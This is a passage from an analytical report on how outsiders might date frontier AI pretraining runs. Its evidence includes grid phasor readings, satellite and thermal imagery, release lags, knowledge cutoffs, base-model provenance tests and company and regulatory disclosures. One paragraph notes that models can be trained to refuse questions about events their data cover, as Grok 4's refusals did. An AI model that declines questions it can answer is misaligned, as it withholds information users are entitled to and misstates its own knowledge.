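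In slides on the study, Chatterjee describes a simulation with two swings, one at 1 Hz and one at 20 Hz, both above a detection threshold of 3.5 megawatts. Only the 1 Hz swing showed up in the PMU data. The slides also give a real case from Texas, where a recorder that samples the full electrical waveform measured a large load swinging by 50 megawatts at 23 Hz. In the PMU data, the same event looked like a swing of 15–20 megawatts at 7.5 Hz.

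This weakness hardly matters for dating pretraining. Training usually cycles at about 1 Hz or slower, and the main international standard requires the better class of PMU to be accurate up to 5 Hz. Even 30 readings a second is far more than the two that Kimpson and colleagues' detector needs. The laboratory was concerned with grid safety, since fast oscillations can strain the shafts of nearby generators.

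### A year of readings beside one data centre

The best evidence from a real site comes from Dominion Energy, a Virginia-based electricity company. In July 2025, after a power line went out of service, its staff noticed swings of 10–15 megawatts on another line and suspected that the local grid was becoming unstable. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues traced the swings to a 100-megawatt data centre whose load rose and fell about 0.4 times a second. The load was already oscillating before the outage, which only pushed more of the site's power through a single line.

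They then examined about a year of PMU data from one of the site's two feeds, starting when the feed went into service in June 2024. From mid-June to early September 2024, the load oscillated at 0.7 Hz, a rhythm that never returned. The 0.4 Hz rhythm appeared almost a year after the site started up. The most common rhythm was 0.2 Hz, or one cycle every five seconds. Each pattern lasted for at least several days.

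Mishra and colleagues did not identify the work the chips were doing, so the periods they recorded may not be training runs. The 0.7 Hz period lasted roughly 80 days, about as long as a typical pretraining run, and its frequency is well within the range expected of training, but other equipment can also produce a regular load. The data do show that an electricity company can pick out the regular swings in a large data centre's load and date changes in them over many months. Nobody has yet compared such a record with the known dates of a run.

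In the Dominion data, the site usually splits its load equally between its two feeds, but in July 2025 it temporarily moved load from one to the other. Someone monitoring only the first feed could have mistaken the change for the end of a run. The swings also faded quickly with distance. At the next large substation they spread over several lines and transformers, and the nearest power plant showed no noticeable response. A PMU therefore has to be close to the site, preferably on the lines that feed it.

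### Who holds the recordings

Dominion keeps these data on its own system, and Mishra and colleagues identify the data centre only as the load at "substation H". A reader can't connect the rhythms to a particular company, let alone a model.

More recordings of this kind may soon exist. On 4 May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main power grid, issued an alert on large computing loads. Such loads had dropped or oscillated within seconds, too fast for grid operators to react, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). In the alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC asks the owners of transmission lines to install recorders at these sites or get access to existing ones. The recorders would run continuously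 at low resolution and switch to high resolution when something unusual happens.

Under the alert, grid planners should also find out what each site is used for, including whether it is AI training or inference. They should review the site's effect on the grid again if, for example, it switches from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. A company that followed all this advice would have both a record of the load and the customer's own description of the work causing it.

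However, NERC can't penalise companies that ignore the alert. NERC wants the recordings sent to planners, grid coordinators and itself for analysing disturbances, and does not ask anyone to publish them. The alert also leaves the sampling rate and storage period to be set for each facility, so a company might delete the readings before an investigator asks for them. A government checking developers on its own territory might get access, but a rival government or a journalist probably wouldn't.

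NERC is working to register computing sites that draw at least 20 megawatts and have a high-voltage connection, which could help with smaller clusters. That would include the 25,000 H100s in the earlier examples, which draw about 34 megawatts, but not a cluster of 5,000.

### What hourly power data could show

Much slower readings would also be useful if they covered a single site. Suppose the 25,000 H100s had their own gas plant and somebody published its hourly output. Based on Latif and colleagues' measurements of one server, the cluster would draw about 8 megawatts when idle, or 23% of the 34 megawatts it would draw during training. Hourly readings would date the jump from idle to full load to within about an hour. Like readings from a once-a-minute meter, they couldn't show whether the chips had started training or serving users.

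Load figures for a whole region would be almost useless, because a change of 26 megawatts is about 0.1% of a 20,000-megawatt load, much less than the ordinary variation over a day. Hourly emissions from an on-site plant could be used in much the same way as its output, provided the plant supplied nobody else and batteries didn't cover part of the load.

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting* points out that a monthly federal dataset covers US power plants, but there is no equivalent for data centres. SynMax sells its own data centre tracking, so it has an interest in stressing this gap. Still, there may be better public data on a gas plant beside a data centre than on the data centre itself.

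Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) gives an example of what such data could add. It describes infrared drone video of Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio, from 31 August 2026. Some of the site's chips are in large weatherproof tents, and a gas plant called Socrates South powers six of the tents. In the video, turbines with 138.8 megawatts of the plant's 200-megawatt capacity (69%) appeared to be running, and four of the six tents (67%) had warm roof vents.

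The close match suggests the plant's activity is a good guide to how many tents are in use. But 138.8 megawatts is the most those turbines can produce, and they may have been producing less. The figure also comes from a single day. An hourly record from the plant could have dated the start-up precisely, and a long fall in output might have revealed a pause.

### Spinning fans

Most public go-live dates, when buildings begin to run computing load, come from satellite photographs. Epoch AI looks for finished roofs, installed cooling equipment and the departure of construction vehicles. These signs show that a building is ready or nearly ready, but moving fans are better evidence that it is working.

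A spinning fan can leave coloured smears in a still satellite image, even though it turns too fast for a satellite to film. Many satellites record red, green and blue light at slightly different moments and then combine them. According to documentation from the satellite company Satellogic, anything that moves between those moments appears in a different place in each colour. The French laboratory CESBIO says the same effect makes aircraft look like small rainbows in images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite. Fan blades show these coloured traces when they are turning but keep their normal colour when still.

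Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats such traces on many fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operational. Snow can be evidence that equipment is not running. In Epoch AI's data, republished by Globaia (2026), a December 2025 image of Alibaba's Zhangbei site shows what looks like snow in some fan openings. Epoch inferred that those chillers were off, because warm air from a working chiller would have melted the snow.

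Neither clue is conclusive. Engineers run fans while testing a new building, a working site may need fewer fans in cold weather, and Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside. The method also requires sharp images. According to Epoch AI, images with pixels of 30 centimetres or smaller are useful for identifying cooling equipment, whereas the free images from Sentinel-2 have pixels 10 metres wide.

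### Heat seen from orbit

Thermal cameras avoid some of these problems because they measure heat directly. The British company SatVu operates HotSat-2, a satellite launched on 30 March 2026. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, which should be enough to tell whether individual buildings and large cooling units are warm. The company claims such images often reveal a data centre's start-up days or weeks before any public announcement.

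SatVu has published little evidence for this claim. Its example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the image probably dates from 2023, before the company's first satellite failed. The image shows which equipment was active and which was idle, but it is a single view of a site that was already running, so it doesn't show that SatVu can date a start-up.

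The first images from HotSat-2 covered two oil refineries and a gas plant. One shows a Cuban refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced that it was producing fuel, according to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026). SatVu released the image on 7 May, after the announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether its analysts recognised the restart in advance. A similar test on a data centre would be much more convincing if the prediction were published first.

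For dating, the time between images of the same site matters more than their resolution. A single satellite can take only occasional snapshots, although SatVu describes its monitoring as continuous. The company planned two launches in 2026 and wants to expand its fleet to eight satellites, which would allow more frequent visits. The World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* (2026) lists HotSat-2's orbit as crossing the equator around noon. Sunshine also warms roofs at that hour, so analysts would probably prefer images from its night passes.

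### Dating by gaps

If one satellite image shows an idle building and the next shows it working, the go-live date lies between them. For example, if monthly images show the building idle on 10 March and working on 10 April, the window is 31 days. Guessing the middle of the window, around 25 March, gives an error of at most about 16 days.

Suppose other evidence shows that a training run there had ended by 31 July. The observer should count from 10 March, the date of the last image in which the building was idle, so the run could have lasted at most 143 days. Counting from 10 April gives 112 days, but would wrongly exclude a run that began in late March.

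With 25,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, 112 days of training uses 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 143 days uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP lies between the two, so one month of uncertainty about the go-live date is enough to make the model's legal status unclear.

If clouds hide the site on 10 March, the last idle image is from 10 February, and the longest possible run rises from 143 to 171 days. If they hide it on 10 April instead, the window for the go-live date grows to 61 days, but the longest possible run is still 143 days.

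Real gaps are often much longer than a month. The table gives three cases from Epoch AI's records, including its pages on sites in Alabama (*Meta Huntsville*, 2026) and South Carolina (*Meta Aiken*, 2026).

| Site | Last view before signs of operation | First sign of operation | Gap | Epoch AI's go-live date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huntsville, Building 1 | 4 November 2025 | 2 February 2026, colour traces on a few fans | 90 days | 4 March 2026 |
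| Prometheus, Buildings 7–10 | 18 May 2026 | 31 August 2026, warm vents in drone video | 105 days | 31 August 2026 |
| Aiken, Building 1 | 8 April 2026 | 7 August 2026, spinning fans in drone images | 121 days | 7 August 2026 |

Each gap is at least 90 days, the median length of a pretraining run in the reference range. A developer could in theory have trained a model at Aiken between the two observations, but the building was unfinished at the first, and installing and testing servers would have taken more time.

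The last column is a poor choice for the earliest possible start of a run. At Prometheus and Aiken, Epoch's date is when somebody saw the buildings working, but the buildings could have started weeks earlier. At Huntsville, Epoch estimated that the building became operational 30 days after colour traces appeared on a few of its fans. The whole building may well have been ready by then, but chips in part of it might have started running sooner.

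Some go-live dates are inferred rather than observed. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) dates the opening of the site's second building to November 2024, partly because its roof had been complete for eight months. Epoch recorded that it was confident of this only in April 2025. Epoch's database has 576 dated entries for 96 sites, an average of six per site, and some are projections.

More frequent images would narrow the window, to seven days in clear weather if SynMax collects weekly images of 886 campuses as it claims. Large sites also open in stages, which can tighten the bound for a large run. Epoch estimates that Prometheus had the computing power of 87,000 H100s on 14 October 2025 and 419,000 on 18 January 2026. A run using the equivalent of 300,000 H100s there can't have reached that size before the first date, though it could have begun on fewer chips.

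These limits apply only to training at that site. A developer can start a run elsewhere, copy a checkpoint to the new building and continue there. The go-live date then bounds only the later part of the run.

### When images contradict the company

Images can also help check announced opening dates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* does this for a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the company building it, announced in October 2024 that work had begun and that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. An image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site, which supports the claim that work had begun.

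On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But by April the company had also rescheduled the first phase for December 2026. Anyone who took the originally announced date as the earliest start of training would have been more than a year too early.

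The Federation's other case is xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines there, while the Federation says xAI had permits for only 15. The dispute was about permits, so it does little to date a training run, but it shows that paperwork can be wrong about how much power a site has available.

The Federation concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction than the activity that follows. It is also more sceptical than Epoch AI about parked cars as evidence, since by themselves they show only that staff are probably on site.

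### Why the end of a run rarely shows

A data center changes visibly as it opens, but it usually looks the same after a training run ends. The chips are too expensive to leave idle, so the developer moves them to inference or the next training job. The fans keep turning and the roof stays warm. In entries republished by Globaia, Epoch estimates that an xAI cluster in Atlanta began operating around February 2025 and reports no significant change in images from August 2025 and July 2026. xAI could have started and finished several runs in the 17 months before the last image.

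A cold building is more informative than a warm one, because if the cooling is off and thermal images show no heat from the chips, no large run is under way there at that moment. Two cold images a month apart don't prove that the site was idle in between, since a large cluster could fit a run into the gap, just as it could between monthly inspections. A warm building is harder to interpret because a developer that has paused training and moved its chips to inference could look the same from orbit as one that is still training.

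## Release dates, knowledge cutoffs and shared base models

The training behind a model must have ended by its release date, a limit that satellite images can rarely provide. At least some of that training happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Both dates are much weaker evidence of when pretraining started, and a new release may not have involved a new pretraining run.

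### From the end of training to release

GPT-4 is the best-known case of a long lag between the end of training and release. According to the system card (a safety report) that OpenAI published with the model, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023, after a long period of testing and adjustment. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training time at 95 days. Subtracting 95 days from the release date would put the start of training in early December 2022, more than three months after training had ended.

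More recent lags are probably shorter, though developers rarely disclose them. Elon Musk said Grok 3's pretraining was complete about six weeks before xAI released the model in February 2025. Reflection AI's Beam needed about 32 days of mid-training and RL after pretraining, not counting any gaps. Testing takes more time, although it can overlap with training. According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in the model and fixing them before a limited preview, and planned to make it generally available some weeks later. The preview date is the better one to use, because the model must have existed by then.

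The dates of the training data can also set an upper limit on the lag. If a model's data run to March, some of its training took place in March or later. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by an independent tester of AI models, gives the OpenAI model a knowledge cutoff of April 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives a release date of 3 September.

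| Model | Evidence about training | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ended in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Grok 3 | Pretraining complete by early January 2025 | 17 February 2025 | At least 6 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4 | Training data run to March 2025 | 22 May 2025 | At most 82 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Knowledge runs to April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | At most 155 days |

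The last two lags start at the latest training on new text. That training may have happened in mid-training or post-training, so pretraining could have ended earlier.

Going by these cases, pretraining of a frontier model probably ends one to seven months before release. For a model released on 30 November, pretraining would have ended between late April and the end of October. This six-month window is wider than the reference range for a run's length, which is 30 to 180 days.

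### How developers state cutoffs and how researchers measure them

Developers don't all mean the same thing by a cutoff. Anthropic publishes a "reliable" cutoff for each model, up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive, and a later cutoff for the training data as a whole. For Claude Sonnet 4, these are January and March 2025. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that some developers, such as Mistral, state no cutoff, and warns that a model's actual knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date.

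Asking the model for its cutoff is less reliable. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) found that xAI's Grok 4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year earlier than xAI's stated date. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, almost three years earlier than OpenAI's stated date.

Researchers can instead test a model on text with known dates. In *Dated Data*, Cheng and colleagues (2024) took models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, and measured their perplexity on *New York Times* articles from different months. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. It began to rise for articles from early 2020, when the Pile's last web crawl took place. They also compared versions of the same text from different dates, because a model should best predict the version closest to the one it trained on. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*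 (2026) applies this second test to five more models and takes the month with the lowest relative perplexity as the effective cutoff.

This method has two problems. Web crawls contain a lot of old text, so the effective cutoff can be well before the date of the crawl. The method also requires the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which developers of closed models usually don't provide.

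Anyone with access to a closed model can still ask it questions about events. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could reliably have answered before the news broke, about seven per week from 2021 to 2025. They scored each answer from 0 to 2, ordered the scores by date, and used an algorithm to find when the average fell sharply. Grok 4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024 and then did much worse, which matches xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024.

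*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, fits the decline more explicitly. It uses 200 multiple-choice questions a month about financial facts, from January 2023 to September 2026. It fits a curve with a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau, and defines the model's boundary as the first month on the low plateau. It repeats the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions to measure how much the boundary moves, and calls a result "tight" if the central 90% of the resampled dates span no more than six months. Even a tight result can therefore be uncertain by more than the length of a typical pretraining run.

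The measured cutoff can also vary with model size. Pęzik and colleagues measured a cutoff of May 2024 for the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 but January 2024 for the 4-billion-parameter version. Google states a cutoff of August 2024 for Gemma 3. The smaller model scored poorly even on events before its measured cutoff, though its scores still fell clearly after that date.

Post-training can also distort the measurement, because developers may train a model to decline questions about events after a stated date, even if its training data cover those events. Grok 4's refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77% around its cutoff. A test that counts refusals as ignorance may measure the developer's refusal policy and miss training on later data.

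### Do two drops mean two training stages?

Several models' averages drop twice in the LLMLagBench results. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and added a smaller amount of newer text later. If so, an outsider could date the data behind each stage separately.

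The paper's own results make it doubtful that the first drop marks the end of a model's main dataset. The first drop is on 19 or 26 February 2023 for five models from four companies: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3 27B, Moonshot's Kimi K2, and two versions of Mistral Medium. Four companies are unlikely to have all ended their main datasets within a week of each other. The questions may get harder after that date, or the web may contain less text about later events.

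DeepSeek's models give another reason for doubt. DeepSeek built V3-0324, R1-0528 and V3.1 on the base model it had pretrained for V3. V3-0324 has an extra drop in September 2023 that the other two lack, so a drop can appear or vanish without any change in the original pretraining. The last drop is more trustworthy, falling on 1, 15 and 22 July 2024 in the three models respectively.

### Why a cutoff barely limits the start

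If a developer collected all its data before starting, pretraining must have begun after the cutoff and can't have lasted longer than the time between the cutoff and the release. But developers often add newer data after training starts, so the run may have begun before the cutoff and lasted longer than that.

In the hypothetical run of 25,000 H100s, pretraining lasted from day 1 to day 100, mid-training lasted from day 111 to day 125, and the release came on day 200. If the mid-training data had included news up to day 105, the model's knowledge cutoff would be day 105. An outsider who assumed that the developer collected all the data before training began would then place the entire run between days 105 and 200, even though pretraining ended on day 100.

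For GPT-6 Astra, the same assumption puts the start of pretraining no earlier than 1 April 2026. Subtracting a month for post-training and testing leaves at most about 125 days, which is an ordinary length for a pretraining run. If OpenAI had really started in 2025 and added the April data in mid-training, the observer could not tell from the estimate that it was wrong.

A knowledge cutoff is better evidence about when training ended. A model that knows about events in April must have received some training in April or later, unless the developer supplies the facts another way, such as through a web search or hidden instructions. Most of the measurement errors above make a cutoff look too early, but an early date is still a valid lower bound on the end of training.

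*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that stated cutoffs have moved closer to release dates. This could mean that developers are finishing models faster, or only that they are adding newer text later in training. It is hard to tell which. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has the same reliable cutoff as Sonnet 4, January 2025, but its training data run to July 2025, four months later than Sonnet 4's. Anthropic may have added newer text to a shared base model, but a new training run on mostly older data would also be consistent with these dates.

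### Why frequent releases don't mean frequent runs

Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. Four 90-day pretraining runs would take almost a year one after another. Even four 21-day runs, as short as any in the reference sample, would take 12 weeks. The release dates don't show whether Google DeepMind ran several at once on different clusters, finished some long before the first release, or made more than one model from the same base.

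DeepSeek's three releases between March and August 2025 came from one pretraining run, plus some further training of the same parameters for V3.1. Counting releases would therefore overstate the number of pretraining runs.

Version numbers are no more reliable. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and concentrated on post-training a smaller model, even though the name suggests a bigger step. OpenAI's published scores suggest that the later change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 involved a better base model, although it sounds minor.

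### Testing whether two models share a base

One clue to whether two models share a base is the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. Much of what a model learns is tied to particular tokens, so replacing the tokeniser usually means pretraining again. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which is good evidence that GPT-4o has a different base. A shared tokeniser is only weak evidence of a shared base, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same tokeniser but have different bases.

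Rare tokens can help distinguish models that share a tokeniser. Some tokens in the tokeniser's vocabulary hardly ever appear in the training text, so the model never learns to use them properly and may be unable to repeat them. If two models fail on different tokens, their training data were probably different. Matching failures are weaker evidence of a shared base model, because a developer might pretrain twice on much the same text. Post-training can also change how a model handles these tokens, so this test has no reliable error rate.

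*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) proposes a statistical test for whether one model derives from another, using only the models' answers. The tester gives both models the same prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. If they agree significantly more often than unrelated models do, one probably derives from the other. In experiments on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs the test flagged were related, and the test found 80–90% of the related pairs.

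These error rates may not apply to frontier models, since the largest model in the experiments had 4 billion parameters. The test also needs unrelated models for comparison, and two separately pretrained models from one company may agree unusually often because they share data and methods, which could make them look related. Heavy RL could make related models look unrelated.

Tests on the parameters are more accurate. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that units within a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes. Two models that started from different random parameters should have their units in unrelated orders, while a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. The tests correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models. Outsiders can't run them on closed models, where they would help most with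 dating.

Matching cutoffs are poor evidence of a shared base. The last drops for the three related DeepSeek models are within three weeks of each other, but Mistral Medium 3 and 3.1 also share theirs, 15 July 2024, with DeepSeek's R1-0528. *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (dprkay, 2026), relies on matching dates in a METR graph instead. The graph gives two unnamed internal Anthropic models the same dates as public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be different checkpoints of the same pretrained model. The scores in each pair differ by only 1.6–1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the graph's trend. dprkay's guess is reasonable, but a shared date alone is thin evidence.

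### OpenAI's list of base models

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist gave outsiders a much better view of the company's base models by publishing their scores going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The chart runs up to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Each score is a log-perplexity (lower is better), the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

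Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the list for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The list covers 13 models, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. They fitted two straight lines to the scores by release date, leaving out the internal model. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that models assigned to a typical token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

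Thirteen models don't necessarily require 13 pretraining runs. If two models score differently, their parameters differ, but OpenAI could have produced the newer one by training an old base for longer. Similar scores don't prove that two models share a base either. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score about the same, though they came out more than a year apart.

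Mowshowitz points out that the scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Although the scores alone would be consistent with OpenAI reusing one base throughout, GPT-4o's new tokeniser makes that very unlikely, and GPT-4.5 was larger than the models around it. OpenAI therefore seems to have pretrained at least four separate base models by early 2025, counting GPT-3.5's. For the models since GPT-5.3, we can tell from the scores that the bases improved, but not how many times OpenAI started again from random parameters.

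gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, tries to work out the recent spacing. The post dates an OpenAI model codenamed Spud to about March 2026. It then guesses that the base of GPT-6.2 Astra was already behind a problem that an OpenAI model had solved before Astra's release, which puts five to six months between the two. Outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months, gw notes, so the gap has room for one such run or several overlapping ones. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and had plenty of spare computing power to use. The explanation is plausible, but the dates rest on a codename and a guess about which model solved the problem.

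Release dates could also have exaggerated the acceleration. Suppose the lag between the end of training and release shrank from seven months for a model released in February 2026 to two months for one released in November. The releases are nine months apart, but training would have ended in July 2025 and September 2026, 14 months apart. The recent rate of improvement would then be about 0.10 a year, still more than four times the earlier rate. Shorter lags alone are therefore unlikely to explain the acceleration.

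The measurements may be unreliable. OpenAI may not have corrected for the change of tokeniser, and Mowshowitz reports that it acknowledges having little test text. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts. One of Ord's objections is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested 19 open-weight reasoning models and got similar results on code, web pages and other material. That weakens the objection, though OpenAI's models could be different.

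For dating runs, the list's omissions are a more serious limit. It has no start or end dates, and it lacks training compute, which Raschka would have liked to see. It also doesn't cover post-training. Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL. Ivanov estimates that open models with equally good bases still improved about half as fast as the open-weight frontier as a whole. OpenAI could therefore have spent months on RL between two releases without adding a point to the chart.

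Public test results wouldn't have revealed the change in pretraining either. Two general capability indices show no comparable break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer answers.

The unreleased model is the most useful entry for dating a run. Outsiders usually learn that a base model exists only when something built on it is released. In this case, they know that a checkpoint that beat GPT-6.2 Astra existed by 22 November 2026, although OpenAI could have measured it partway through pretraining.

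## Company statements, legal notices, filings and hiring

Developers sometimes announce that a training run has begun or ended. This puts a firm limit on one of the run's dates, provided outsiders can tell which model and stage of training the company means. European regulators can ask for better records than the public sees. Financial accounts and job advertisements are much weaker evidence.

### What a public statement dates

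If a company announces that training has begun, the announcement date is the latest possible start. If it announces that training has finished, the date is the latest possible end of whichever stage the company means.

On 28 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model" but didn't name the model. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI forms safety committee and starts building next AI model* (2024) presumed it was GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, 275 days after the announcement, and GPT-5 in August 2025, 436 days after it.

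Suppose pretraining ended one to seven months before release, the range suggested by earlier cases. If the model was GPT-4.5, pretraining went on for two to eight months after the announcement. If it was GPT-5, the figure is seven to thirteen months. GPT-4.5 seems more likely because it used more training compute, but that is a guess. So even a true statement from the developer can leave the length of a run very uncertain if the model has no name. ("Recently" adds an unknown number of weeks as well.)

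In a post reproduced on the website Backlist, Elon Musk wrote that V9-Medium, a base model for xAI's Grok, "has finished training", that fine-tuning was under way and that RL would begin in a few days. "Finished" therefore meant roughly the end of pretraining. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported the news on 9 June, with a public release planned for the middle of the month. Later in June, Grok 4.5, which xAI built on V9, was still only in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla while RL continued, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. Taking Musk's statement as the end of the whole run would have put that end at least a couple of weeks too early.

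On 10 November, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had entered RL after pretraining, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). Pretraining had therefore ended by that date, but his statement doesn't help to date its start.

Musk's statements about Grok 5 give a minimum length for its training run, but that minimum could easily be wrong. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, covers a year of his remarks. On 8 April 2026 he said seven models were training on xAI's Colossus 2 site, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. On 4 August he said the company planned to include 25 years of SpaceX's data in Grok 5's training. If Grok 5 was one of the seven and its training was unfinished on 4 August, its run had lasted at least 118 days by then.

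But the 118 days are a lower bound only if one run continued throughout. Musk didn't say which of the large models would become Grok 5. xAI spent six to eight months rewriting its training software, and may have abandoned one attempt and restarted from random parameters. The new data could also have gone into a late stage of training, long after pretraining ended.

### How often the dates held

Statements about past or current events look much more reliable than forecasts, though there are too few cases to calculate a meaningful success rate. Five statements were of this kind: OpenAI's in 2024, Musk's on Grok 3's completed pretraining, and his three in 2026 on V9-Medium, Grok 4.8 and the seven models. None appears to have been false, although neither company has published logs that would confirm them.

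xAI missed all three Grok release targets discussed here. R&D World reported that the company had delayed Grok 5 beyond its planned launch at the end of 2025. The next target was the first quarter of 2026, and in early December the model was still unreleased, according to 凤凰网. In November, Musk had suggested that Grok 5 might need another two or three months. V9-Medium's public release also missed its mid-June target. Because all three misses come from one company with a reputation for ambitious schedules, it would be unfair to apply the same failure rate to every company.

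These were forecasts of release dates, which can slip for reasons unrelated to training, so subtracting a typical run length from a planned release date is a poor way to estimate when training started. Relative dates cause a similar problem. The software company MindStudio published xAI's plans in *xAI's Grok Roadmap* (2026) on 1 May and later had to warn readers that "two to three weeks" had meant late May.

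Forecasts of capacity have the same weakness. In 2025, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, expected Colossus 2 to be fully training large models early in 2026, if xAI could raise the money for the chips. Musk's April statement fits that forecast, but an observer still couldn't tell whether a particular run began in January or March.

### Motives

Developers choose what to announce knowing that investors, rivals and regulators will see it. A company raising money has reason to announce a large run as soon as it starts and to call it finished as soon as pretraining ends. But fear of helping rivals discourages disclosure, and probably explains why most companies give no dates.

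Regulatory scrutiny can also change what a developer has an incentive to disclose. A developer subject to a compute limit may prefer to describe one long run as several short ones. If there is an agreed pause, it has reason to announce promptly that training has stopped and to say little about when it resumes.

I trust a statement more when it goes against the speaker's interest. For example, Musk conceded in November that Grok 4.8 was worse than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which makes his account of the model's delay a little easier to believe. Securities filings also deserve more weight than social media posts, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. According to 凤凰网, a SpaceX filing describes Colossus 2 as training Grok 5 while also supplying computing power to Anthropic. That is better evidence that a run was under way than a post would be, but it doesn't give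 a start date.

### What EU law requires

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The second condition matters most for dating a training run because, according to the Act's preamble, developers allocate computing power in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold.

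The hypothetical developer with 25,000 H100s planned from the outset to use about ten times the threshold, so its two weeks to notify the Commission could begin and end before day 1 of training. If it had expected to stay below that level, it would have crossed the threshold on the twelfth day of computing and had until about day 26 to notify. A notice therefore shows that a large run is planned, under way or complete, but the Commission can't infer a start date from it without knowing when the developer made its plans.

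The public doesn't see the notice. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but the list doesn't have to include training dates.

The Act separately requires developers to keep technical documentation that includes training time, and to give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of complying with the Act, provides a form for this documentation. On the form, developers describe the period they are measuring and give its length in both calendar days and chip-days. The description shows which stages the figure covers.

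If a developer reports both 100 calendar days and 2.5 million H100-days, dividing the second by the first gives an average of 25,000 chips. The AI Office could then compare that number with the size of the cluster and calculate the compute independently.

National authorities can obtain the information through the AI Office, but the public has no right to it. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing what they have documented. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model, but the report need not include training dates.

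### What company accounts show

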